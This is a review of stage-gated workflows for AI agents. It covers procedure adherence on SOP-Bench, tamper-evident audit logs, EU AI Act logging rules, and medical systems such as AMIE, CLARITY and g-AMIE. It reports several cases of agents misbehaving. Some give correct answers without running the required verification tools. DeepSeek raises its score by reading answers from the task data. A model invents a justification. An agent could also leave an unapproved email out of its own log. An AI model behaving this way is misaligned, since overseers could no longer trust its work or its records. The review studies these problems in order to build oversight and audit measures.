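
| Model | Correct, whole procedure | Of which ungrounded | Correct, step by step | Of which ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
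| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

Schabert and Peters describe the ungrounded answers as produced without any of the prescribed verification tools. Their measure would also include answers for which the agent called some of the tools but fewer than half.

Across the four models, step-by-step delivery cut the number of correct but ungrounded answers from 112 to 3 and raised the number of correct, grounded answers from 147 to 175. Total correct answers fell from 259 to 178 out of 360, or from 72% to 49%. A bank would have trouble defending the 112 ungrounded answers to a regulator, because the agent had not done the checks that justify them. But an agent that completes every check and is right only half the time is no use to the bank either.

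It is unclear why overall success fell so far, but the warehouse-inspection domain, which the researchers excluded, shows one way this can happen. Its barcode tool reported a match if the order number was even, which contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that relied on the tool could therefore score at most 58.7%. DeepSeek scored 45% when given the procedure step by step and 57% when given the whole procedure. The second score was higher because DeepSeek ignored the tool and read the barcode result from a column in the task data. The step records revealed this fault in the benchmark, which the higher score had hidden.

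### How much the adherence figures prove

Adherence as defined here is a loose standard. It doesn't account for the order of the calls, the values the agent entered or whether the agent used the results. In the five-tool loan application, an agent that verified identity, fetched the credit report and recorded an approval without running either assessment would pass, because three tools out of five is 0.6.

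The ungrounded rate of 2.1–4.5% includes only successes in which the agent missed more than half the expected tools. Cao and colleagues found a much higher rate, 27–78%, because they counted a success as faulty for even a single false sentence.

Step-by-step delivery improved adherence at any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. But when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, it lowered adherence for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.

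Requiring every tool may be too strict, because some cases end early for good reason. For example, an applicant who fails the identity check should never reach the credit check. SOP-Bench does not list which tools each case needs, so the researchers tried to infer the lists from correct runs. Lists from whole-procedure runs made the step-by-step runs look worse, and lists from step-by-step runs had the opposite effect, by a similar amount. Ungrounded answers fell for Ministral under every definition the researchers tried, but for the larger models the fall depends on the definition.

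The main results already contain some of this bias. In two branching domains, the expected tools came from the majority of correct whole-procedure runs. Without those domains, grounded success rose by 8.8 points for Ministral and 5.0 for DeepSeek, and the losses for GLM and Kimi disappeared. But this comparison favors the steps, because one of the excluded domains is video classification, where they did worst.

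Other parts of the design favour the steps. The decision rules come at the end of a procedure, and a model that hasn't seen them yet can't use them to guess the answer, so some of the fall in ungrounded answers comes from the setup. In a preliminary test, rewriting the procedures with explicit rules raised DeepSeek's overall success from 61% to 83%. The rewrite also raised the ungrounded share of the model's correct answers from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the clearer rules let it infer an answer without calling the tools.

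The researchers also used the step records from pilot runs to correct the procedures. The pilot runs used the same tasks as the later tests, and the researchers made no similar effort with the whole-procedure conversations. In customer service, the records showed that the model was escalating cases before considering whether they were already resolved. Reordering the rules cut the disadvantage of step-by-step delivery from 14 points to 4. These corrections bias the comparison, but they are also good evidence that step records help people find mistakes in a procedure.

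The evidence on predictability is weaker than the evidence on adherence. Path consistency rose significantly only for DeepSeek and GLM. On the dangerous goods procedure, which has a fixed sequence of steps, GLM went from six different routes to one. In customer service and email sorting, the most common route covered only 21–37% of runs, since different cases call for different branches. Ministral took more distinct routes when given one step at a time than when given the whole procedure. The server fixes the order of the steps in advance, but not the tool calls the model makes within them. For a branching procedure, it is more useful to test whether the agent took a permitted route, which requires a list of permitted routes like the one in JourneyBench.

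### What a useful record holds

Any agent that acts through ordinary software can have a log of its tool calls, whether it receives the procedure one step at a time or all at once. Schabert and Peters calculated adherence from such logs in both conditions, so they overstate the difference when they argue that only step-by-step delivery leaves an audit trail. Step-by-step delivery does add structure to the record, because each report belongs to a known step and contains the inputs and the conclusion. When the agent has the whole procedure, an auditor has to work out from the conversation which step it was trying to carry out.

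For the risk assessment in the loan application, a complete entry might look like this.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stage and version | Risk assessment, procedure version 3 | Which rules applied that day |
| Inputs | Applicant ID, financial status "Fair" | Whether the model passed on the right values |
| Output | Risk level "acceptable" | What the tool returned |
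| Reason for the transition | "Acceptable" leads to the decision stage | Whether the rules allowed the move |
| Approver | A loan officer's account, the terms approved, the time | Whether a person authorised this loan |

The inputs matter because a list of tool names would not reveal when the right tool ran on the wrong value, as with the mistaken credit score in JourneyBench.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system that handles decisions such as insurance appeals and also records reasons. When a model chooses the next step, the program logs the choice and the model's stated reason before the step runs, so nobody can write a reason afterwards to fit the result. Human review has its own small state machine, in which a case waits, goes to a named reviewer, and ends in approval, rejection or a timeout. The program logs every change of state.

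The approver field needs particular care because a click recorded by the agent's own interface shows only that the interface registered a click. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The server has no such permission for this email, so the firm's claim is false.

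Zhao argues more broadly that a claim about an agent can be checked only if someone has fixed four things beforehand: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent follows the lending procedure" specifies none of these. "Every loan approved in March had an earlier risk assessment under version 3, according to the orchestrator's log and the risk tool's own log" comes much closer. An auditor can find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should call the claim undecidable and name the record, because a step missing from the log may still have been carried out.

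### Tamper-evident logs and missing entries

A log is useful as evidence only if nobody can quietly edit it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In Seck's system, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ),

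where cᵢ is the content of entry i, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and SHA-256 is the formula. If someone changes entry 40 from "high" risk to "acceptable", its hash no longer matches the one stored with it, and neither does any later hash in the chain.

Someone who controls the entire log can recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, and the forged chain will pass the check. To prevent this, an outside party must hold a recent hash as a checkpoint. The method goes back to a 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) gives Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, as its large-scale example.

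Hash chains protect the entries in a log but cannot reveal an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system with outside checkpoints, therefore excludes completeness from its goals. Madatha's phase-gated system for coding agents logs the link from a requirement to its test only if the agent reports it. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

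Zhao also gives a short proof that no analysis of the agent's own log can solve this. An agent that sends only approved emails can produce the same log as one that also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out. Any method that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second. Contradicting the claim is easier, because it takes only one authenticated email with no permission in a complete permission log.

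The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. In a stage-gated workflow, the orchestrator runs outside the model, so its log can show when the model has reported a check it never ran. But the lender controls both the orchestrator and the model, so the credit bureau's own record of the enquiry would be stronger evidence. Checking each log against the other would reveal missing entries as well as invented ones. *Notarized Agents* (2026) develops this idea by having the service that receives a call issue the receipt. Even then, a lack of receipts could mean that the agent did nothing or that it used a service that doesn't issue them.

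### What a log cannot show about reasons

Even a complete, authentic record shows only what the agent did. Cao and colleagues concede that their audit would not catch an agent that reached the right result through faulty reasoning. They suggest recording the model's reasoning too, which would take extra time and tokens.

A recorded reason is stronger evidence when code chose the transition than when a model did. If code sent the applicant from risk assessment to the decision stage, the reason is the rule and the value that triggered it, and an auditor can rerun the rule and get the same answer. If a model chose, the reason is text the model wrote about its choice, which can be false, like the "project terminated" clause that a model made up in the purchasing tests. Seck's system records the reason before the step, which shows when the model gave it but not that it caused the choice.

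A permission in the authorisation log shows that someone with access to an account approved particular terms, but not that they read them. This matters for the clinician sign-off that some medical systems require.

### Legal duties to keep logs

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, sets its start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives credit assessment as an example of the first group, which had faced a deadline of August 2026, and medical devices as an example of the second.

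Systems already on the market when the duty begins are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so a lender's credit agent may have to keep logs while a shop's returns agent does not.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26(6) of the Act sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. A borrower can dispute a loan long after six months, so a lender has reason to keep its records longer where privacy law allows.

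Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring once the system is in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified each match. It does not require a lender's log to show that each step of the lending procedure ran.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. The paper proposes also recording when authority passes between them, how they repair misunderstandings, when a person checks the system, and who is responsible for the final decision. This is one reading of the law, and regulators have not yet applied the duty to anyone. Technical standards may settle some of the detail, but in late September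 2026 Zhao found that the international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and its European counterpart was still awaiting approval.

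## Medical interviews divided into phases

A doctor taking a history cannot list the questions in advance, as a lender can list the checks for a loan, because each question depends on the patient's earlier answers. Two medical systems from 2025 therefore fix only the broad order of the conversation and let a model choose the questions. Their most important gate determines whether enough questions have been asked.

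### The three phases of AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for diagnostic conversations by text chat. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg et al., 2025) describes a version that also accepts skin photos, electrocardiogram (ECG) tracings and documents such as blood test reports. This version runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, with no extra medical training.

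The first phase is history taking. AMIE keeps a patient profile that covers symptoms, medications and past illnesses, along with a ranked list of missing information. After the first few exchanges, it starts a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient does not see. A separate model call uses the conversation and the list of diagnoses to determine whether AMIE has enough information to move on. If not, AMIE asks about one of the gaps, updates its records and repeats the process.

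In one published conversation, a patient describes a rash. The profile lists the rash's appearance as missing information, so AMIE asks for photos. The photos make it more confident that the patient has scabies, and it then asks about the husband's symptoms to find out whether the condition is contagious.

AMIE begins the second phase, diagnosis and management, by asking more questions to test the diagnoses on its list. It continues until another model call determines that the list is ready to present. AMIE then gives the patient five to ten ranked possibilities with the evidence for each, followed by a plan for tests and treatment. In the third phase, it answers the patient's questions. When the conversation ends, it writes a structured summary that a clinician could review.

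A model decides these transitions, as in the travel-booking orchestrator, but the decision is much simpler. Each phase has only one successor, so the model only chooses when to move on. A wrong choice can end the interview too early or make it too long.

Saab and colleagues concede that the framework's fixed order is too rigid when, for example, a patient mentions an allergy after hearing the treatment plan. They don't describe a way to return from the third phase to the second. The profile can also be out of date. In another published conversation, the patient sends a link to thyroid test results at turn 1, but the profile still lists them as missing. AMIE discusses the results only after the patient asks about them at turn 6.

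### The same model with and without the phases

Saab and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated prompt might achieve much of this without a framework. In simulated consultations, they compared AMIE with its underlying Gemini model, given only instructions for the relevant medical field. This baseline had no phases and did not base its questions on gaps in a profile, so it is closer to a free-form agent than to a prompt that describes the whole procedure.

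The simulated patients came from four sets of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote the scenarios and judged the conversations, with access to the true diagnosis. Each cell below lists the figure for the model without the framework first, then the figure for AMIE.

| Cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in top ten | Conversations with made-up information | Quality of plan (1–5) |
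|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photos (PAD-UFES-20) | 75% → 84% | 86% → 90% | 0% → 0% | 4.14 → 4.18 |
| Skin photos (SCIN) | 49% → 54% | 71% → 74% | 1% → 1% | 3.60 → 3.89 |
| Clinical documents | 89% → 98% | 96% → 98% | 0% → 4% | 4.48 → 4.57 |
| ECG tracings | 20% → 28% | 46% → 61% | 0% → 1% | 3.60 → 3.64 |

With the framework, the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 5 to 9 percentage points more often. For skin photos and documents, much of this gain came from better ranking, because the model usually had the correct diagnosis somewhere in its list even without the framework. For ECGs, the framework also found many diagnoses that the model had left off its list without it.

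AMIE made things up slightly more often, mainly when it had documents to read. The judge counted invented symptoms and misremembered answers as made-up information, but not wrong diagnoses. An invented detail in one conversation out of 25 is worth taking seriously in a system that writes a summary for a clinician, although Saab and colleagues call the rates negligible.

The scores for gathering information hardly changed, rising from 4.00 to 4.17 out of 5 for documents and by 0.05 or less for the other cases. The framework may therefore have helped the model weigh the answers more than it helped it ask better questions. However, this score mostly reflects the manner of the interview, such as asking open questions and listening actively, so the judge could have overlooked a well-chosen question.

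The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the phases, because AMIE makes extra model calls to update the profile, revise the diagnoses and decide whether to continue, and any of these could improve the result. PolicyGuide addressed a similar problem by testing its verifier without the graph. The equivalent test here would use a free-form agent that keeps the same profile and list of diagnoses but decides for itself when to present them.

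Some evidence suggests that the automatic judge is reasonable. On conversations from an earlier text-only study, its rankings agreed with a specialist's about as well as a second specialist's did. That check covered information gathering, treatment plans and made-up information, but not images.

### AMIE against primary care physicians

The better-known result comes from a randomised study with patient actors. In each of 105 scenarios, the same actor had one text consultation with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Three specialists rated each consultation. AMIE did better than the physicians on 29 of 32 general measures, including diagnostic accuracy, and on 7 of 9 measures of handling images and documents.

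The study shows that a system with phases can outperform physicians in text chat, but without a free-form arm, it can't show that the phases were the reason. In the simulations, the same model without the framework ranked the right diagnosis first only 5 to 9 percentage points less often, so it might have done well against the physicians too.

The format probably favoured AMIE, because physicians rarely work by text chat alone and could not see or examine the patient. The actors playing patients also seemed to appreciate that AMIE described the photos it received. In one example, the physician used the photos to reach a diagnosis but never mentioned them to the patient. Differences in writing style may also have let the raters tell which consultations were AMIE's. All the patients were actors, although a Boston clinic has since tried AMIE with real patients.

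### CLARITY's six stages

*CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a state machine that directs patients on a national telehealth platform in Russia to a suitable specialist. It uses the language model GigaChat within its stages, alongside several smaller classifiers.

| Stage | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Initialization | Greets the patient and asks what is wrong |
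| Information collection | Asks about symptoms and medical history |
| Diagnostic hypothesis and routing | Suggests possible diagnoses, with a specialist and an explanation for each |
| Moderation | Blocks prohibited or unsafe topics |
| Emergency | Follows a fixed protocol, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance |
| Free dialogue | Answers questions that fall outside the script |

Each transition has a list of conditions and takes place only if all of them are true. If no transition qualifies, the program goes to a default stage. In the paper's notation,

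δ(q, w) = q′ if the conditions for moving to q′ are met, and q_d otherwise,

where q is the current stage, w is the patient's message together with the earlier conversation, and q_d is the default stage. The formal description doesn't identify q_d with any of the six stages, but free dialogue serves the same purpose. If a patient asks a question instead of answering one, a classifier detects this and the language model replies freely. This gives the patient some room to depart from the script without abandoning it.

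A small classifier, trained on 2,500 medical conversations, controls the move from collecting information to suggesting a specialist. AMIE uses a language model for the same job. A separate classifier is easy to test by itself. This one's F1 score, which penalises misses and false alarms equally, was 0.78 out of 1.

Users' complaints suggest that this gate may open too early. In a first pilot with 1,534 consultations, 31% of the users surveyed said that CLARITY had asked too few questions. Only 18% found the consultation fully useful, and 55% found it partly useful. The average consultation took 2 minutes 13 seconds, which Shaposhnikov and colleagues compare favourably with six or seven minutes for a general practitioner. Consultations may be shorter partly because CLARITY skips questions it should ask. The team lists ending the questions too early among the possible causes it plans to investigate.

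### How accurately CLARITY routes patients

The accuracy figures come from 360 staged conversations. Two doctors played the patient and the doctor in half of them, and an actor talked to CLARITY in the rest. Medical experts then chose suitable specialists for each conversation, and the researchers compared CLARITY's choices with theirs.

CLARITY's first choice of specialist matched an expert's 77% of the time. The paper also reports 96% for the top three, but by a generous standard that counts a success if any of CLARITY's three specialists is among the expert's three.

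The abstract describes the routing as better than human, but the paper gives no score for a human doctor on the same conversations. The most useful comparison would be how often two experts agreed on their first choice. If they agreed 77% of the time, CLARITY would agree with an expert about as often as another expert does.

It is much weaker at detecting emergencies. In a test on 682 conversations labelled by three physicians, it found only 49% of the emergencies. The clinical partners chose the detector's setting to keep false alarms below 2% of non-urgent cases, because every alert goes to an on-call physician. All users also fill in a separate questionnaire about warning signs, which may catch some of the missed emergencies.

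In use, CLARITY flagged 7.4% of conversations as urgent, which Shaposhnikov and colleagues note is similar to figures from emergency departments. A similar rate doesn't show that the detector flagged the right patients, because false alarms can offset missed emergencies in the total.

A second, larger pilot handled 55,856 conversations in two months, and 54.7% of them ended with possible diagnoses and a referral. This is good evidence that a stage-gated workflow can operate at scale in a health service. The pilot did not track what happened to patients afterwards or compare the workflow with a free-form version, so it provides no evidence that the stages improved care.

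### A triage tree with 449 nodes

AMIE and CLARITY have a few broad stages, but the triage system of Silva and colleagues at Sword Health, described earlier, follows a detailed decision tree. The tree is up to 19 levels deep, but each node has only about two outgoing routes on average. The router therefore usually chooses between two next questions or stays at the current node, while a model with the whole tree in its prompt has to identify the current node among all 449.

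Across the ten model configurations, the staged system reached the correct node on 88.2% of turns, compared with 58.8% for the single prompt. The weakest model, Qwen3 30B, gained the most, rising from 14.9% to 66.7%. Two smaller models could not be included because the complete tree did not fit in their prompts.

With stages, nine of the ten configurations scored between 87.7% and 92.1%, despite large differences in the models' abilities. This suggests that some of the remaining errors come from the test's strict scoring of requests for clarification. The test measured only whether the system reached the right node, not how many patients would have received the right care.

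The program can move through several nodes after a single message, so it skips upcoming questions that the patient has already answered. This avoids the repetition that irritated customers in Dennis and colleagues' orchestrated insurance conversations.

Silva and colleagues tested the common worry that staged systems' replies sound mechanical. They selected 50 turns on which both the staged system and the single prompt had reached the right node, with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort writing the messages. Three physical therapists judged 97.3% of the staged system's messages acceptable, compared with 100% for the single prompt. Among acceptable messages, average quality was 3.67 out of 4 with stages and 3.62 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test excluded turns on which either design had reached the wrong node, when replies are most likely to sound odd.

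Keeping the tree outside the prompt also lets clinicians change a question or a route without anyone rewriting the agent's code. Before a new version goes live, the program checks it for nodes that no route reaches, routes that lead to missing nodes, and loops with no exit. These checks can't establish that the medical content is right, but they find faults that would be hard to spot in a 120,000-token prompt.

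Like AMIE, the system has difficulty with late information. It moves only forwards unless the tree contains a route back, so a patient who corrects an earlier answer may remain on the wrong branch. Silva and colleagues warn that small misreadings can add up over a long conversation until the recorded position no longer fits what the patient has said. They suggest periodically checking the position against the whole conversation and returning to an earlier node when the two do not match.

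### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a free-form assistant for the public, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it in the same month with 60 written cases. They ran each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, for 960 answers in all. The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

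- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention in the next day or two
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

The widely reported result is that the assistant under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. All 64 answers were about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each presented with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the assistant recognised every emergency.

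The assistant also erred in the other direction and told 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when the case included a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable.

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a suicide helpline, separately from the model's reply. The banner is a safety gate and, like CLARITY's emergency detector, helps only when it detects the situation it is meant for. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it appeared in none, although the patient was in just as much danger.

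### How the answer format changes the result

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned how much of the headline figure came from the test itself. The original prompt required the assistant to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. The team gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the case and the answer format.

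| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Like a patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but the under-triage rate varied threefold. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free-text answers into letters, and they scored every missed emergency as a C. Many of these answers were more cautious than a C suggests, because the scoring kept only the main recommendation. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high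 or could not be taken. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

Free text can also look better than multiple choice. In an earlier part of the study, which used the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Based on results like this, the team first argued that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but it has since withdrawn that as a general claim.

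This reply does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself, and they ran only one of the 16 versions of each case. On that version, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies. Each format also produced a new answer, so the team can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. A physician who reviewed a small sample considered most of the advice safe and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. This disagreement is important because asthma accounted for most of the errors behind the study's headline result.

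### Why these figures do not compare architectures

Neither study tested a staged system. Each case also consisted of a single message and a single answer, so there were no transitions between turns for stages to control and no chance to ask a follow-up question.

Comparing the results with those of a staged system from another study would be no better. CLARITY's detector missed 51% of emergencies and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52%, but these similar figures don't show that stages make no difference. CLARITY's figure reflects a limit on false alarms that its clinical partners chose, and was measured over hundreds of conversations. ChatGPT Health's figure comes from two conditions and depends heavily on how the researchers asked for the answer.

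Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which the patient's answers to follow-up questions are written in advance, so that a model can ask before it decides. Adding a staged version of the same model would make the test a comparison of architectures. That comparison would have many relevant cases. By the team's rough count, 60% of the free-text answers in the existing test made urgent care conditional on information the model did not yet have, and 37% included a question that the patient had no chance to answer.

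## Waiting for a clinician's approval

The version of AMIE described in the previous section gives patients its ranked diagnoses as soon as a model call marks the list as ready. A clinic could not deploy such a system as is, because diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities for which a licensed professional must be accountable. One solution is to make human approval a gate. The system may gather information on its own, but a clinician must approve anything that amounts to medical advice before the patient sees it.

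### How guardrailed AMIE works

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of AMIE with this gate built in. During the interview, g-AMIE may not give "individualized medical advice", which the paper defines as a diagnosis for the particular patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a drug, test, referral or change of diet.

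g-AMIE's interview has three phases, each with its own prompt. In the first, the model takes a general history until it has enough information for an initial list of possible diagnoses. In the second, it asks targeted questions to choose between them until it is confident in a refined diagnosis. Both phases also end if they reach a maximum number of turns, so the interview always finishes but may be incomplete. In the third, the model summarises the patient's answers, asks for corrections, takes questions and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

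The researchers prompted the model not to give advice, but they did not rely on that alone, because worried patients press for answers and a model trained to be helpful may give them. A second model therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. It gets at most three attempts per turn, to limit the patient's wait. Even people find it hard to separate information from advice: three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on only 80% of them. The second model matched the final labels 96% of the time, although the researchers had tuned its prompt on the same set of conversations.

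After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with sections for what the patient reports (subjective), measurable findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It then drafts a message to the patient. A physician opens the note, the message and the full transcript in a web page called the clinician cockpit. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The oversight is asynchronous, meaning the physician can do this at any time after the interview.

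Only the final gate in the workflow depends on a person. A model or a turn limit ends the first two phases, and another model decides what counts as advice.

### Urgent advice also has to wait

One of the published conversations shows a strength and a weakness of this design. A 47-year-old woman, played by an actor, describes burning stomach pain, nausea and weight loss. In the third phase, g-AMIE summarises her symptoms and asks whether it has missed anything. She then mentions for the first time that she vomited twice the week before and that the vomit seemed to contain coffee grounds, a typical sign of bleeding in the stomach. Without that question, the physician might never have heard about it.

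But g-AMIE only tells her that this can be a sign of something significant, that the information is now in her record, and that a doctor will email instructions. The rules forbid it from advising her to go to hospital, because that would be a recommendation tailored to her. A gate that holds back all advice also delays urgent advice, so a real service would need a separate emergency route, like the one in CLARITY.

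The overseeing physicians noticed a similar gap and, in interviews after the study, asked for more than two options, including phoning the patient, ordering tests and calling an ambulance.

### The simulated trial

The team tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with patient actors. Half involved conditions that physician associates are expected to handle independently under British guidance. Each actor played a scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then acted as overseers, without being told who had done each interview, and 19 others rated the results.

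| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Warning-sign symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automatic rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
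| Favourable rating for overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE may have given advice in six of its 60 interviews, all borderline cases, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log. One of the physicians clearly broke the rule against giving advice by promising to order blood work before the overseer had seen the case. However, only one evaluator judged each interview, and the students' disagreements suggest that a second evaluator might have classified some interviews differently.

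The comparison with clinicians needs more caution than the table suggests. Physicians learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and normally share their thinking with the patient, so they had to suppress a habit in this workflow. None of them had been trained in it or in consulting by text. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, say the study probably significantly underestimates clinicians and does not show that g-AMIE is superior to them. The study also didn't include a version of the AI without the phases or the second model, so it can't show what either contributed.

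### What the overseers changed

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. This comparison is rough because the consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study. It also doesn't show how oversight compares with an ordinary appointment, which a clinic would want to know. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer, and overseers described the editing as mentally demanding.

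The independent raters considered the overseer's decision after these reviews appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3%, they thought the overseer had not edited the message to the patient properly, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. They rated even fewer decisions appropriate for the two groups of clinicians, at 40% and 28%.

Editing did not reliably improve the diagnoses either. The overseers' changes improved g-AMIE's diagnostic quality in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Their changes to the clinicians' cases tended to help, but improved the diagnoses in only 12 of the physicians' 60 cases and 10 of the other group's. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this difference could be regression towards the mean, since g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse. In the treatment plans, editing improved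 follow-up but worsened the choice of tests.

The earlier standard for automatic gates, that a check does net harm if it spoils more good answers than it rescues, is too harsh here because the overseers were checking more than diagnostic quality. They added missing safety advice and, according to the team's own review of the edits, consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. Some of the disagreement between overseers and raters may also have arisen because they had no shared clinic in mind, so they could differ over which tests were available or whom the note was for. Still, making a physician accountable for each message did not reliably improve the messages.

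### Real patients in Boston

The Boston clinic from the previous section used a different kind of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults who had booked an urgent care appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice. Each patient chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and the clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

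This version of AMIE was also staged, with five phases (intake, history taking, checking its hypotheses, presenting an assessment and wrapping up), each with its own prompt and logic. It kept the same kind of running records as the multimodal version, but it could sometimes revise its assessment during the last phase, which makes it less rigid.

It had no approval gate, though. In the fourth phase, AMIE told patients the possible diagnoses directly, worded as topics to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing, but saw AMIE's messages no earlier than the patient did. The physician had instructions to stop the chat for any of four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient.

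Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. They spoke up three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as upcoming.

Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. The final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinic had normally sent AMIE's list to the treating clinician in advance, so some of the agreement may have arisen because the list influenced the diagnosis. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases than in the 46 confirmed by a test, but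 its accuracy was high in those too.

In a blinded comparison, evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. But the clinicians had advantages over AMIE, including access to the patient's records, the chance to do a physical examination, and AMIE's transcript.

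### What the Boston study cannot show

The study had a single arm, so every patient used AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it therefore cannot support claims about how much AMIE improves on the clinic's usual workflow. The study also does not show whether the five phases helped.

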